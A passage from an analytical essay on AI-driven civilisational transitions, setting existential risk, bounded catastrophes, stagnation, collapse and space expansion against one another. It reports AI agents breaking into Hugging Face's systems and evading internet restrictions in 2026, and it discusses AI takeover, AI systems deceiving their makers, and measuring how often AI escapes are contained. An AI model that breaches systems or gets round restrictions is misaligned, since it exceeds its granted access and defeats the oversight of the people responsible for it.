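But Bostrom acknowledged that humanity's values and ability to cooperate might vary by degrees and affect the long-run outcome by degrees. He suggested working towards a civilisation that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and otherwise to find acceptable compromises.

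Beckstead agreed that the range of possible outcomes was the key issue. He added that the size of the future doesn't by itself show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes, unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations converge on something near the best outcome. That seems right, and the arguments for convergence don't justify such confidence.

Part of the dispute depends on how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a change to count as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers don't agree on the exact definition. If losing half is enough, maxipok (the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe) covers many of the changes that interest Beckstead, but if only a loss of 99 per cent counts, it leaves most of them out.

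Thorstad questions an assumption that Bostrom and Beckstead share, arguing in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk makes it less valuable to reduce that risk. If civilisation had a 20 per cent chance of ending in every century, it would survive four centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would raise that average only to five. Such a high risk would also reduce the value of better institutions, since they wouldn't have long to do any good, so the argument doesn't favour either side.

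### Two groups of futures or a continuous range

Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and every future in which it survives is worth 100. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 1 to the expected value, and there is no other way to increase it. If the values of those futures are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, the same reduction in risk adds only 0.5, while raising their average value by one point adds 0.8.

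In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future that achieves 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, figures close to his own views. On these assumptions, removing all risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10). Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90), or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would gain as much as removing all the risk.

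These figures show the potential gain but don't account for how easily anyone could achieve it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his own position, and he doesn't claim that improving good futures should take priority over survival.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers several defences of the two-group picture. One compares good societies to objects near a planet, which either get pulled in by its gravity or escape. According to another, the best use of resources is so much better than any other that every future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. But even if that is true, rival groups could divide up space. If people who used resources in the best way controlled a third of the galaxies, the future would be about a third as good as it could be, and each additional galaxy they controlled would make it slightly better. A group's initial share could depend on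 its power during the transition.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks maxipok could still be a valuable rule of thumb even if its strong form is false. It may work well for choosing between ways to prevent an engineered pandemic. But it is a poor guide to choices that reduce risk by concentrating power, because it ignores any lasting harm too small to count as a catastrophe.

### American or Chinese dominance

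Many people who think the effects of present actions fade over time make exceptions for extinction and AI takeover. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that the exception for takeover is hard to justify. The AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who says the result would be bad has to judge that civilisation worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to say whether world domination by the United States or by China would be better after superintelligence.

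The example is a plausible case of contingency, because which country leads could depend on a few political decisions, a technical discovery or a war. It is harder to say how much of the difference would last. American and Chinese institutions now differ greatly in their courts, elections and treatment of public criticism, but two empires that began with different constitutions could grow more alike, or a ruler's whim could change either one unpredictably.

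Which country dominates could make a permanent difference, and even a small one would matter. Suppose that a good future is worth 100, a poor one 20 and extinction 0, and that dominance by one country has a 55 per cent chance of leading to the good future, while dominance by its rival has a 50 per cent chance. The expected values are 64 and 60. On these figures, the choice of country matters about as much as a change of six percentage points in the risk of extinction. But nobody has a reliable way to establish a gap of five percentage points, and many people in Washington and Beijing would disagree about which country deserved the higher figure.

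One response to MacAskill is that human civilisations would resemble one another far more than any of them would resemble one run by AI. People in different countries love their children, dislike pain and enjoy friendship, whereas an AI system might care about none of these. Forethought doubts that these shared preferences would be enough to lead people to a nearly ideal future. If only a very narrow range of futures is nearly ideal, people would need something more to guide them all there. Moral arguments that would convince any intelligent being could do this, but they might convince AI systems as well.

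This reply works only if the range is narrow. Someone who would be satisfied with any peaceful world full of friendship and happiness can, without contradiction, expect both countries to achieve it eventually and fear that AI systems would not. People who share MacAskill's demanding view of what makes a future good will find his challenge much harder to answer.

### Whether a civilisation run by AI would be worse

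People alive during a violent AI takeover would have good reason to oppose it, whatever happened later. Whether the resulting civilisation would be worse in the long run depends on what the machines were like and which values one uses to judge them.

- Someone who cares only about happiness could prefer a vast civilisation of joyful machines to a human one.
- Someone who values human relationships, traditions or self-government would count their loss as a serious harm even if the machines were happy.
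- By the machines' own standards, their civilisation might be a great success, in the same way that a conqueror may be pleased with an empire.

If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, intelligent machines might discover them, but they might not care.

How a ruler gains power is also evidence about how they will use it. Forethought's essay argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so they would probably rule worse than an average person. Similarly, an AI system that deceived its makers and took control by force has shown that it is willing to override others, which a randomly chosen AI system has not.

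This gives people a consistent reason to expect an AI takeover to be bad without having an opinion about every contest between countries. But the reason applies equally to a human coup, so anyone who accepts it should also expect the long-term future to be worse if a small group of people seized control of the world.

The value of preventing extinction also depends on whether another civilisation would replace humanity and how good it would be. MacAskill's estimates imply a roughly 75 per cent chance that, if humanity went extinct, another species or aliens would take its place in this region of space. If they would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first seems.

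### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates in Forethought's essay that the expected variance in the future's value (how widely the possible values are spread) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance falls when events rule out some futures or make others much more likely.

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If events before 2100 reduced the variance by a third, a well-informed observer in that year would put the chance of the good outcome at about 79 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on what had happened. That would be an extraordinary amount of uncertainty to resolve in one century, but the observer's best guess would still have about a 21 per cent chance of being wrong.

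MacAskill's estimate is a judgement that he doesn't derive from data, and nobody will be able to check it in 2100, because the rest of the future will still be unknown. It also depends on events he regards as uncertain. In the shorter Forethought summary, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three, and says he isn't very confident that the technologies for making values last will appear in our lifetimes.

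A fall in variance doesn't show that people can choose the result. A coin toss that decided which country led the transition could determine much of the result without anyone choosing it.

### Whether anyone can steer

To steer the transition, people would have to know which outcomes were better, be able to bring them about, and act in time. MacAskill tries to reduce how much they would need to know by aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a society that can guide itself to a near-best future before it has decided what that future is. It would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. This is close to the civilisation Bostrom recommended to Beckstead. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes practical steps in the same direction, including expiry dates for important treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

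Whether anyone would act in time is easier to study, because several companies tried to slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

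OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model release planned for October, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

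In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same.

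These decisions show that people can change the pace of AI development. A few executives did so within weeks, which also suggests that different executives might have acted differently. But the companies mostly acted after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the first serious mistake were irreversible.

The events also show how competition limits what one company can do. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its release, though access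 was restricted at first.

A short pause matters very little in the long run if it only delays the same future by a few weeks. It could matter much more if engineers used the time to find a dangerous flaw, or if a more careful company took the lead. The pauses of 2026 are therefore good evidence that people can change the timing of the transition, but weak evidence that they can change its long-term outcome.

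Governments could impose rules on all the companies at once. Trump has instead promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He has since chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

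The US government's position might have been different under another president. But no American president could slow Chinese companies by law, so a lasting change of pace would need an agreement with China. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. Such a channel could help them deal with an accident, but to slow development together, each country would also need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

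## How the transition compares with bounded risks and other long-run futures

Governments already plan for wars, epidemics and the failure of essential systems. These can kill a great many people, but humanity has so far recovered from all of them. Whether AI belongs on the same list of dangers, as some people think, depends on what counts as recovery.

A *bounded risk* is the risk of a harm that is limited in extent and duration, after which civilisation can return to roughly its former course. More exactly, a bounded harm meets three conditions:

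1. Enough people, knowledge and resources survive for rebuilding.
2. The damage and the recovery together take up only a tiny fraction of civilisation's future.
3. Civilisation then continues much as it would have done without the harm, though perhaps later.

On a graph of value over time, the curve dips, then either returns to its old path or follows the same path some years later.

Bounded harms can still be enormous. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls a disaster that destroys global civilisation but allows recovery "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He adds that perhaps, morally, we should regard both this and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Existential risks, however, "threaten the entire future of humanity", as he puts it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

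Some harms are neither bounded nor existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classifies a catastrophe as less than existential if humans survive, civilisation keeps or can restore enough capacity for a viable future, and people keep or can regain real influence over it. These conditions don't require civilisation to return to its former course. If survivors of a war built a decent society that was permanently 5 per cent worse than the one they lost, the harm would be unbounded, but few people would call it an existential catastrophe.

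### Four test cases

Suppose two neighbouring countries destroy each other's largest cities with nuclear weapons. Tens of millions of people might die at once, and smoke from the fires could block sunlight and ruin harvests on other continents for years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US government, reports that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. A regional war would probably do less damage than that. The smoke would eventually clear, and most countries would still have their governments, factories and universities, so the war would meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because the war might end the taboo on using nuclear weapons or frighten governments into giving them up, and either change could last long after the famine ended.

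A pandemic that killed 10 per cent of people would cause more than 800 million deaths and return the world's population to about its 2015 level. The Black Death may have killed a similar share of humanity in the fourteenth century, including a third of Europeans. Civilisation survived, and Europe's population recovered in roughly two centuries. The shortage of workers also raised wages and weakened serfdom in much of western Europe, which some economic historians think helped bring about industrialisation. If they are right, and industrialisation would not have happened anyway, the plague changed civilisation's course even though the loss of population was temporary.

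A large cyberattack is the clearest bounded case of the four. If criminals used AI to shut down banks, hospitals and power grids in a dozen countries, people could die for lack of clean water or medical care. But buildings and skills would survive, and engineers could restore most systems from backups. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days. Recovery would take longer if the attack destroyed large transformers, which manufacturers may need more than a year to replace. The harm would become unbounded only if the attackers gained something lasting, such as control of a country's automated weapons.

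Suppose industrial civilisation collapses and the survivors take 1,000 years to rebuild it. In the earlier worked example, the value of civilisation rises from 1 to 10 over 1,000 years and stays there until a fixed end date a million years from now. If value first fell to 0.5 for 1,000 years and then made the same rise, the future would lose 9,500 of its 9,995,500 units of value, or less than 0.1 per cent. A permanent 1 per cent reduction in value would remove about ten times as much. On this measure, the length of a dark age matters far less than whether the people who come out of it build a similar civilisation.

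Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. The historical evidence for his view is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, every collapse so far has been local, so advanced societies elsewhere could carry on. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours. They would also find less of the easily mined coal that powered early industry, although they would have scrap metal and some of our books.

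### When a bounded harm stops being bounded

The damage a disaster does is a poor guide to whether it is bounded. In February 1933, a fire gutted the German parliament building, which builders could have repaired within a few years. The government used the fire to suspend civil liberties "until further notice", and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. A government with machines that obeyed it might not fall, so emergency surveillance introduced during a pandemic could remain for as long as the machines enforced it. The lasting harm would then come from the response rather than the disease.

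A harm can also become unbounded if recovery fails. Sienicki and Sienicki break the route from an AI failure to an existential outcome into steps: the failure has real effects, these spread widely, people fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the means of survival or recovery fail. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, since people live in very different places and can adapt. Someone who argues that an AI-designed disease would cause extinction therefore has to explain why isolated groups would not survive it.

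A combination of disasters may not be bounded even if each one would be on its own. After a nuclear war, a country might have too few doctors and too little food to contain an epidemic it could easily have handled before. Recovery takes time, during which the survivors are exposed to further disasters.

### Ways of classifying the future

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and *posthumanity*. By posthumanity he means a radical change in the human condition, such as an enormous population or very long lives, which need not involve any change to human biology. In this scheme, a singularity is a fast route to posthumanity rather than a separate family. Bostrom's graph shows it as a line rising steeply into the posthuman region, while another line climbs there slowly.

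He thinks recurrent collapse and plateau become less likely the further ahead we look, because both require civilisation to stay within a narrow band. For collapse to recur for ever, its cause has to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough to something more stable, the chance that the pattern lasts beyond 20 cycles is 12 per cent, and beyond 50 it is about 0.5 per cent.

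This argument supports the view that civilisation will eventually leave its present condition, but it gives little basis for judging how good the result will be. A posthuman civilisation might be free and happy or ruled by an immortal tyrant, and Bostrom's scheme puts both outcomes in the same family.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of trajectory: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical, the last of which involves expansion into space. They doubt that the status quo can last, especially because of slow astronomical changes. Even if civilisation avoided every war and every disruptive invention, the brightening Sun would eventually force it to leave the Earth or die, and leaving would put it on an astronomical trajectory.

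Bostrom reaches the same conclusion on a much shorter timescale. He calculated in the 2000s that if the world economy kept growing at the rate of the previous half-century, it would be nearly 50 times larger by 2100. By that estimate, even ordinary growth would make the world very different within a century.

Karnofsky starts later, after AI has transformed science and technology, and describes three possible futures:

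- In *full discretionary lock-in*, a government or coalition can fix whatever features of its society it chooses, indefinitely.
- With *predictable competitive dynamics*, rivalry continues, but it favours the most productive and aggressive beings so strongly that anyone could foresee what sort of being would fill the galaxy.
- In *true dynamism*, societies stay free to change, and important events remain unpredictable. People might have to protect this freedom deliberately, with measures that prevent the other two outcomes.

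Karnofsky argues that the century that decided between these outcomes would have a strong claim to be the most important in history, even if the result was true dynamism. That seems right as long as the protections hold. If they soon failed, later generations would face the same choice again, and that century's decision would have mattered much less.

He also thinks the transition would matter even if its effects weren't permanent, because it would be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. This supports the significance premise but not the persistence premise, since later events could still erase whatever people achieved.

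*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) uses finer divisions. It narrows a large set of possibilities to ten long-term scenarios, using methods from futures studies that treat technology and society as shaping each other. The scenarios are meant to illustrate a range of futures, and the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is.

### Where the categories overlap

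A singularity that killed everyone would count as extinction in Bostrom's scheme, and as both a technological transformation and a catastrophe in Baum and colleagues' scheme. If the machines survived and kept developing, any of Karnofsky's three futures could still happen without people.

A singularity that led to space settlement would also fall into several categories. Bostrom would probably call the result posthuman, and Baum and colleagues would count it as a technological transformation that became astronomical. In Karnofsky's terms, the settlers might live under permanent rules, compete predictably or change freely. A singularity might also cause a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites a theory that a civilisation whose growth keeps accelerating either burns out or deliberately curbs its expansion.

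Because these futures overlap, forecasters can't add their probabilities to get the chance that at least one will happen. Suppose someone gives technological transformation a 40 per cent chance and space expansion a 30 per cent chance, and thinks expansion would happen only after a transformation. The chance of at least one is then 40 per cent, not 70. Forecasters also can't treat singularity and extinction as mutually exclusive, because a singularity could cause extinction.

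### Six possibilities compared

The possibilities in the table are therefore not exclusive. The transition is an event that could lead to any of the others.

| Possibility | Duration of the effect | Possibility of recovery | Can it be good as well as bad? | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity-style transition | Decades to the whole future | Depends on whether people can still correct mistakes | Yes | Weak: trends in AI, but no past case |
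| Bounded catastrophe | Days to centuries | Yes, by definition | Mostly bad | Good for natural hazards, mixed for human ones |
| Extinction | Permanent | None for humans | Bad on almost any view | Fair for natural causes, weak for new technologies |
| Stagnation | Decades to many thousands of years | Usually | Yes | Good for slowdowns, weak for permanence |
| Repeated collapse | Probably thousands of years | After each collapse, until the pattern ends | Mostly bad | Weak: only local collapses so far |
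| Space expansion | Up to billions of years | Very hard to reverse | Yes | Good on the physics, weak on the politics |

The transition's effects have the widest range of possible durations, because it might change civilisation's course or only its timing. Its potential benefits are also large. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) separates familiar threats such as nuclear holocaust from transforming technologies such as machine intelligence, which present unprecedented opportunities as well as risks. Unlike preventing nuclear war, which would sacrifice nothing people want, permanently preventing advanced AI might deprive the world of cures for most diseases.

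*Bounded catastrophes* have the best evidence, at least when their causes are natural. Willis and colleagues report that an asteroid about 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, strikes roughly once in 100,000 years, and that a supereruption occurs about once in 15,000 years. The evidence on human causes is much more uneven. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for estimating the risk of an engineered one.

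Our species' long survival shows that the yearly risk of *extinction* from natural causes is low, but it is little guide to the risk from weapons and machines that are new or not yet invented. The available estimates are mostly personal judgements. Bostrom quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave it no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom warns that scholars who believe the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

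*Stagnation* could be mild, with comfortable lives and few new inventions, and it would give people longer to prepare for dangerous technologies. But it might leave them with dangers they could not remove. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 a year, a civilisation that stagnated for 10,000 years would have a 63 per cent chance of dying out in that time.

Permanent stagnation is hard to explain. Bostrom sees no physical law that would stop progress just above the present level, and he thinks a long series of difficult steps would delay a patient civilisation but not stop it. People might choose to stop, but every country and every secret laboratory would have to keep to that choice for tens of thousands of years. Mind control or total surveillance might achieve that, but either would change life so much that the result might no longer count as stagnation.

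The most detailed study of repeated collapse is a model by Blanco and colleagues. They simulate ten futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. A civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades and starts again with part of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run, and the civilisations are active 38 to 100 per cent of the time.

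These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. In the future with the lowest activity, called "Living with the Land", civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. A century later, it gets a tenth of the original resources back and uses them up in 24 years. If this cycle repeats, civilisation is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, which matches the simulation's 38 per cent. The two futures that never collapse have no depletion and no random disasters.

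Blanco and colleagues say they didn't base the values for collapse and recovery on observation. Civilisation always recovers in their model, so we can't use it to predict whether survivors would really rebuild. It is more useful for comparing precautions. In most of the futures where civilisation collapses, how fast it uses up resources and how much it has left for rebuilding matter most. Stores such as the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples, are a practical way to keep more for rebuilding.

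Space expansion might begin soon after a transition. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home. The first division of star systems could be permanent, so the rule for dividing them would matter a great deal. Letting whoever reaches a system first keep it would favour the most powerful groups at the time, while an auction would favour the richest.

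The physics of expanding into space is better understood than the motives for doing so. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, several researchers have suggested that long-lived civilisations might expand slowly or not at all. A civilisation could still decide to expand after 10,000 years at home, but it could not call back fast, independent settlers once it had sent them out.

### Whether another civilisation would replace humanity

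Human extinction would be permanent, but it might not leave this region of space empty. MacAskill's estimates imply a roughly 75 per cent chance that another species or aliens would take humanity's place. This calculation uses an even chance that another species would do so and, if none did, an even chance that aliens would (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

Let r be the probability that another civilisation replaces humanity after extinction, and q the value of that replacement relative to human civilisation. If humanity's future is worth V, the expected loss from extinction is (1 − rq)V. With r at 0.75 and an equally good replacement (q = 1), the expected loss is 0.25V, which matches the example in Forethought's essay of a 75 per cent reduction in the loss. If the replacement would be half as good, the expected loss is 0.625V. If it would be more than a third better, extinction would raise the expected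 value of the distant future, though it would still kill everyone now alive.

The value of r depends on how people die out. An engineered virus that infected only humans would leave other mammals to evolve, but an asteroid impact that killed every large animal might leave only the aliens, so r would be closer to 0.5. If AI killed everyone, the machines would probably be the replacement.

Both of MacAskill's probabilities are guesses. Complex animals have existed for over 500 million years, and as far as anyone knows only one lineage has developed advanced technology. Even that single case is hard to interpret, because nobody would be here to consider the question if it hadn't happened.

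If MacAskill is roughly right, some other disasters become more important relative to extinction. A permanent tyranny would prevent any better civilisation from taking over. If it would also make the future worthless, preventing it would save the whole of V, four times as much as preventing an equally likely extinction with r at 0.75 and q at 1. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future would therefore have more reason to worry about who controls a singularity, and relatively less reason to worry only about whether humans survive it.

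### How the methods differ

A government can assess many bounded risks by multiplying how often a harm happens by how much damage it does. Willis and colleagues give rates that work out to about a 0.7 per cent chance of a supereruption in any century, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of a 300-metre asteroid strike. Officials can combine such figures with estimates of deaths and lost production to decide how much to spend on telescopes or food stores.

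People can also learn from failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and engineers designed later jets differently. This worked because the crashes didn't prevent later flights.

A one-time transition offers far less of this. No earlier society has invented AGI, so we can't calculate a rate. Farming and the industrial revolution are possible precedents, but two cases give little guidance, and neither involved machines that could do research. If the transition ended in permanent rule by a few people, those rulers might learn from the result, but nobody else could use the lesson to try again.

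The contrast is only partial, because the risk of nuclear war is also uncertain. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 per cent, although governments have studied nuclear weapons for decades. They still recommend specific preparations for recovering from a nuclear war, such as stocks of food and medicine. They list no response and recovery measures for AI risk because its possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. They found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling.

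Researchers can still gather evidence about parts of the transition that happen more than once. They can measure how often AI agents evade restrictions, how long people take to notice, and whether people can stop the agents. If people contained all of the first 50 escapes, then by a standard statistical rule they could be 95 per cent confident that containment would fail in fewer than about 6 per cent of similar escapes. But the next escape might involve a much more capable system, and the estimate might not apply to it.

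Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. Danger may grow if capability rises faster than control, although a widening gap can still leave a safe margin and a constant one may already be unsafe. There is no agreed scale for capability or control, so researchers can use the gap to decide what to measure but can't yet use it to estimate the probability of disaster.

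### Treating AI as a set of bounded risks

One response to these difficulties is to divide AI into problems that people already know how to study. Much of the danger comes from AI making known threats worse. Willis and colleagues list nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the risks it could amplify. Governments could deal with cyberattacks through better security, engineered diseases through vaccines, and faulty systems by monitoring them and reverting to earlier versions.

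Officials can check whether this approach is working, and voters can support it without accepting any theory about superintelligence or the next million years. It would also reduce many existential risks, because an AI system or a group of plotters might need to carry out a cyberattack or release a disease to take power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, little else may be necessary for the next few decades.

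But a list of bounded harms leaves out changes that cause no disaster. Suppose an elected leader used AI to dismantle every check on their power without causing any deaths or lowering national income. An assessment based on deaths and economic damage would record no harm, even if nobody could ever remove the leader's chosen successors. Gradual disempowerment might even look like a success, since people could grow richer while losing influence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint that need not begin with a catastrophe.

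Measures against bounded harms can also conflict with keeping the future open. A single world agency controlling all powerful computers might be very good at preventing cyberattacks and engineered plagues, but Hanson's worry about strong central powers would apply to it.

It makes sense to use the methods for bounded risks wherever they work, and to ask whether people could later reverse each policy. The two sides disagree mainly about how much this approach leaves out. People who expect every serious AI failure to be correctable can rely on ordinary risk management, but those who think even one might be permanent can't wait for a failure to happen before learning how to prevent it.

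### How a catastrophe could affect the transition

A bounded catastrophe could have consequences far beyond its direct damage if it happened before or during a singularity-style transition. The most obvious effect would be to delay the transition. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. A war over Taiwan might set AI back by several years. If the delay changed nothing else, it would matter very little in the long run.

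Preventing the transition altogether would take much more. Bostrom conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. A single collapse would stop research permanently only if the survivors could never rebuild or decided never to try. Repeated collapses might prevent the transition if they always came before AGI was developed. For example, if each new civilisation needed 400 years to develop AGI but lasted only 300, none would succeed. But if one preserved enough knowledge to save its successor 100 years, the successor could develop AGI.

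Distortion seems more likely than prevention, and more important than delay. A catastrophe could change which country leads, how cautious its government is and what its people value. Suppose the transition now has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a good future and would otherwise lead to a worthless one. If a collapse lowered that chance to 50 per cent for a rebuilt civilisation, the expected value of the future would fall by a sixth. The 1,000-year dark age in the earlier example reduced it by less than a thousandth. But a rebuilt civilisation might instead be wiser than ours, and the expected value would then rise.

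The timing of a setback would matter most once progress had sped up. A country that lost two years to an epidemic could ordinarily catch up with its rivals, but during a transition they might use those two years to secure a permanent advantage. In that case, an otherwise bounded harm would help determine who controlled the future.

Fear of a catastrophe could distort the transition as well. Governments at war might give machines command of weapons before testing them properly, and frightened citizens might accept surveillance they would otherwise reject. But a near miss can make leaders more careful. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A serious but limited AI accident might lead to similar agreements, unless each government took it as a reason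 not to let the other get ahead.

The transition could in turn affect other risks, such as pandemics. AI could make it easier to design a deadly virus but also faster to produce vaccines, so the danger might rise before it fell. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation that survived the arrival of superintelligence might be much safer, because it would have better foresight and might spread beyond one planet. A plague would probably do only bounded harm to such a civilisation, but the harm might not be bounded if the plague struck during the transition.
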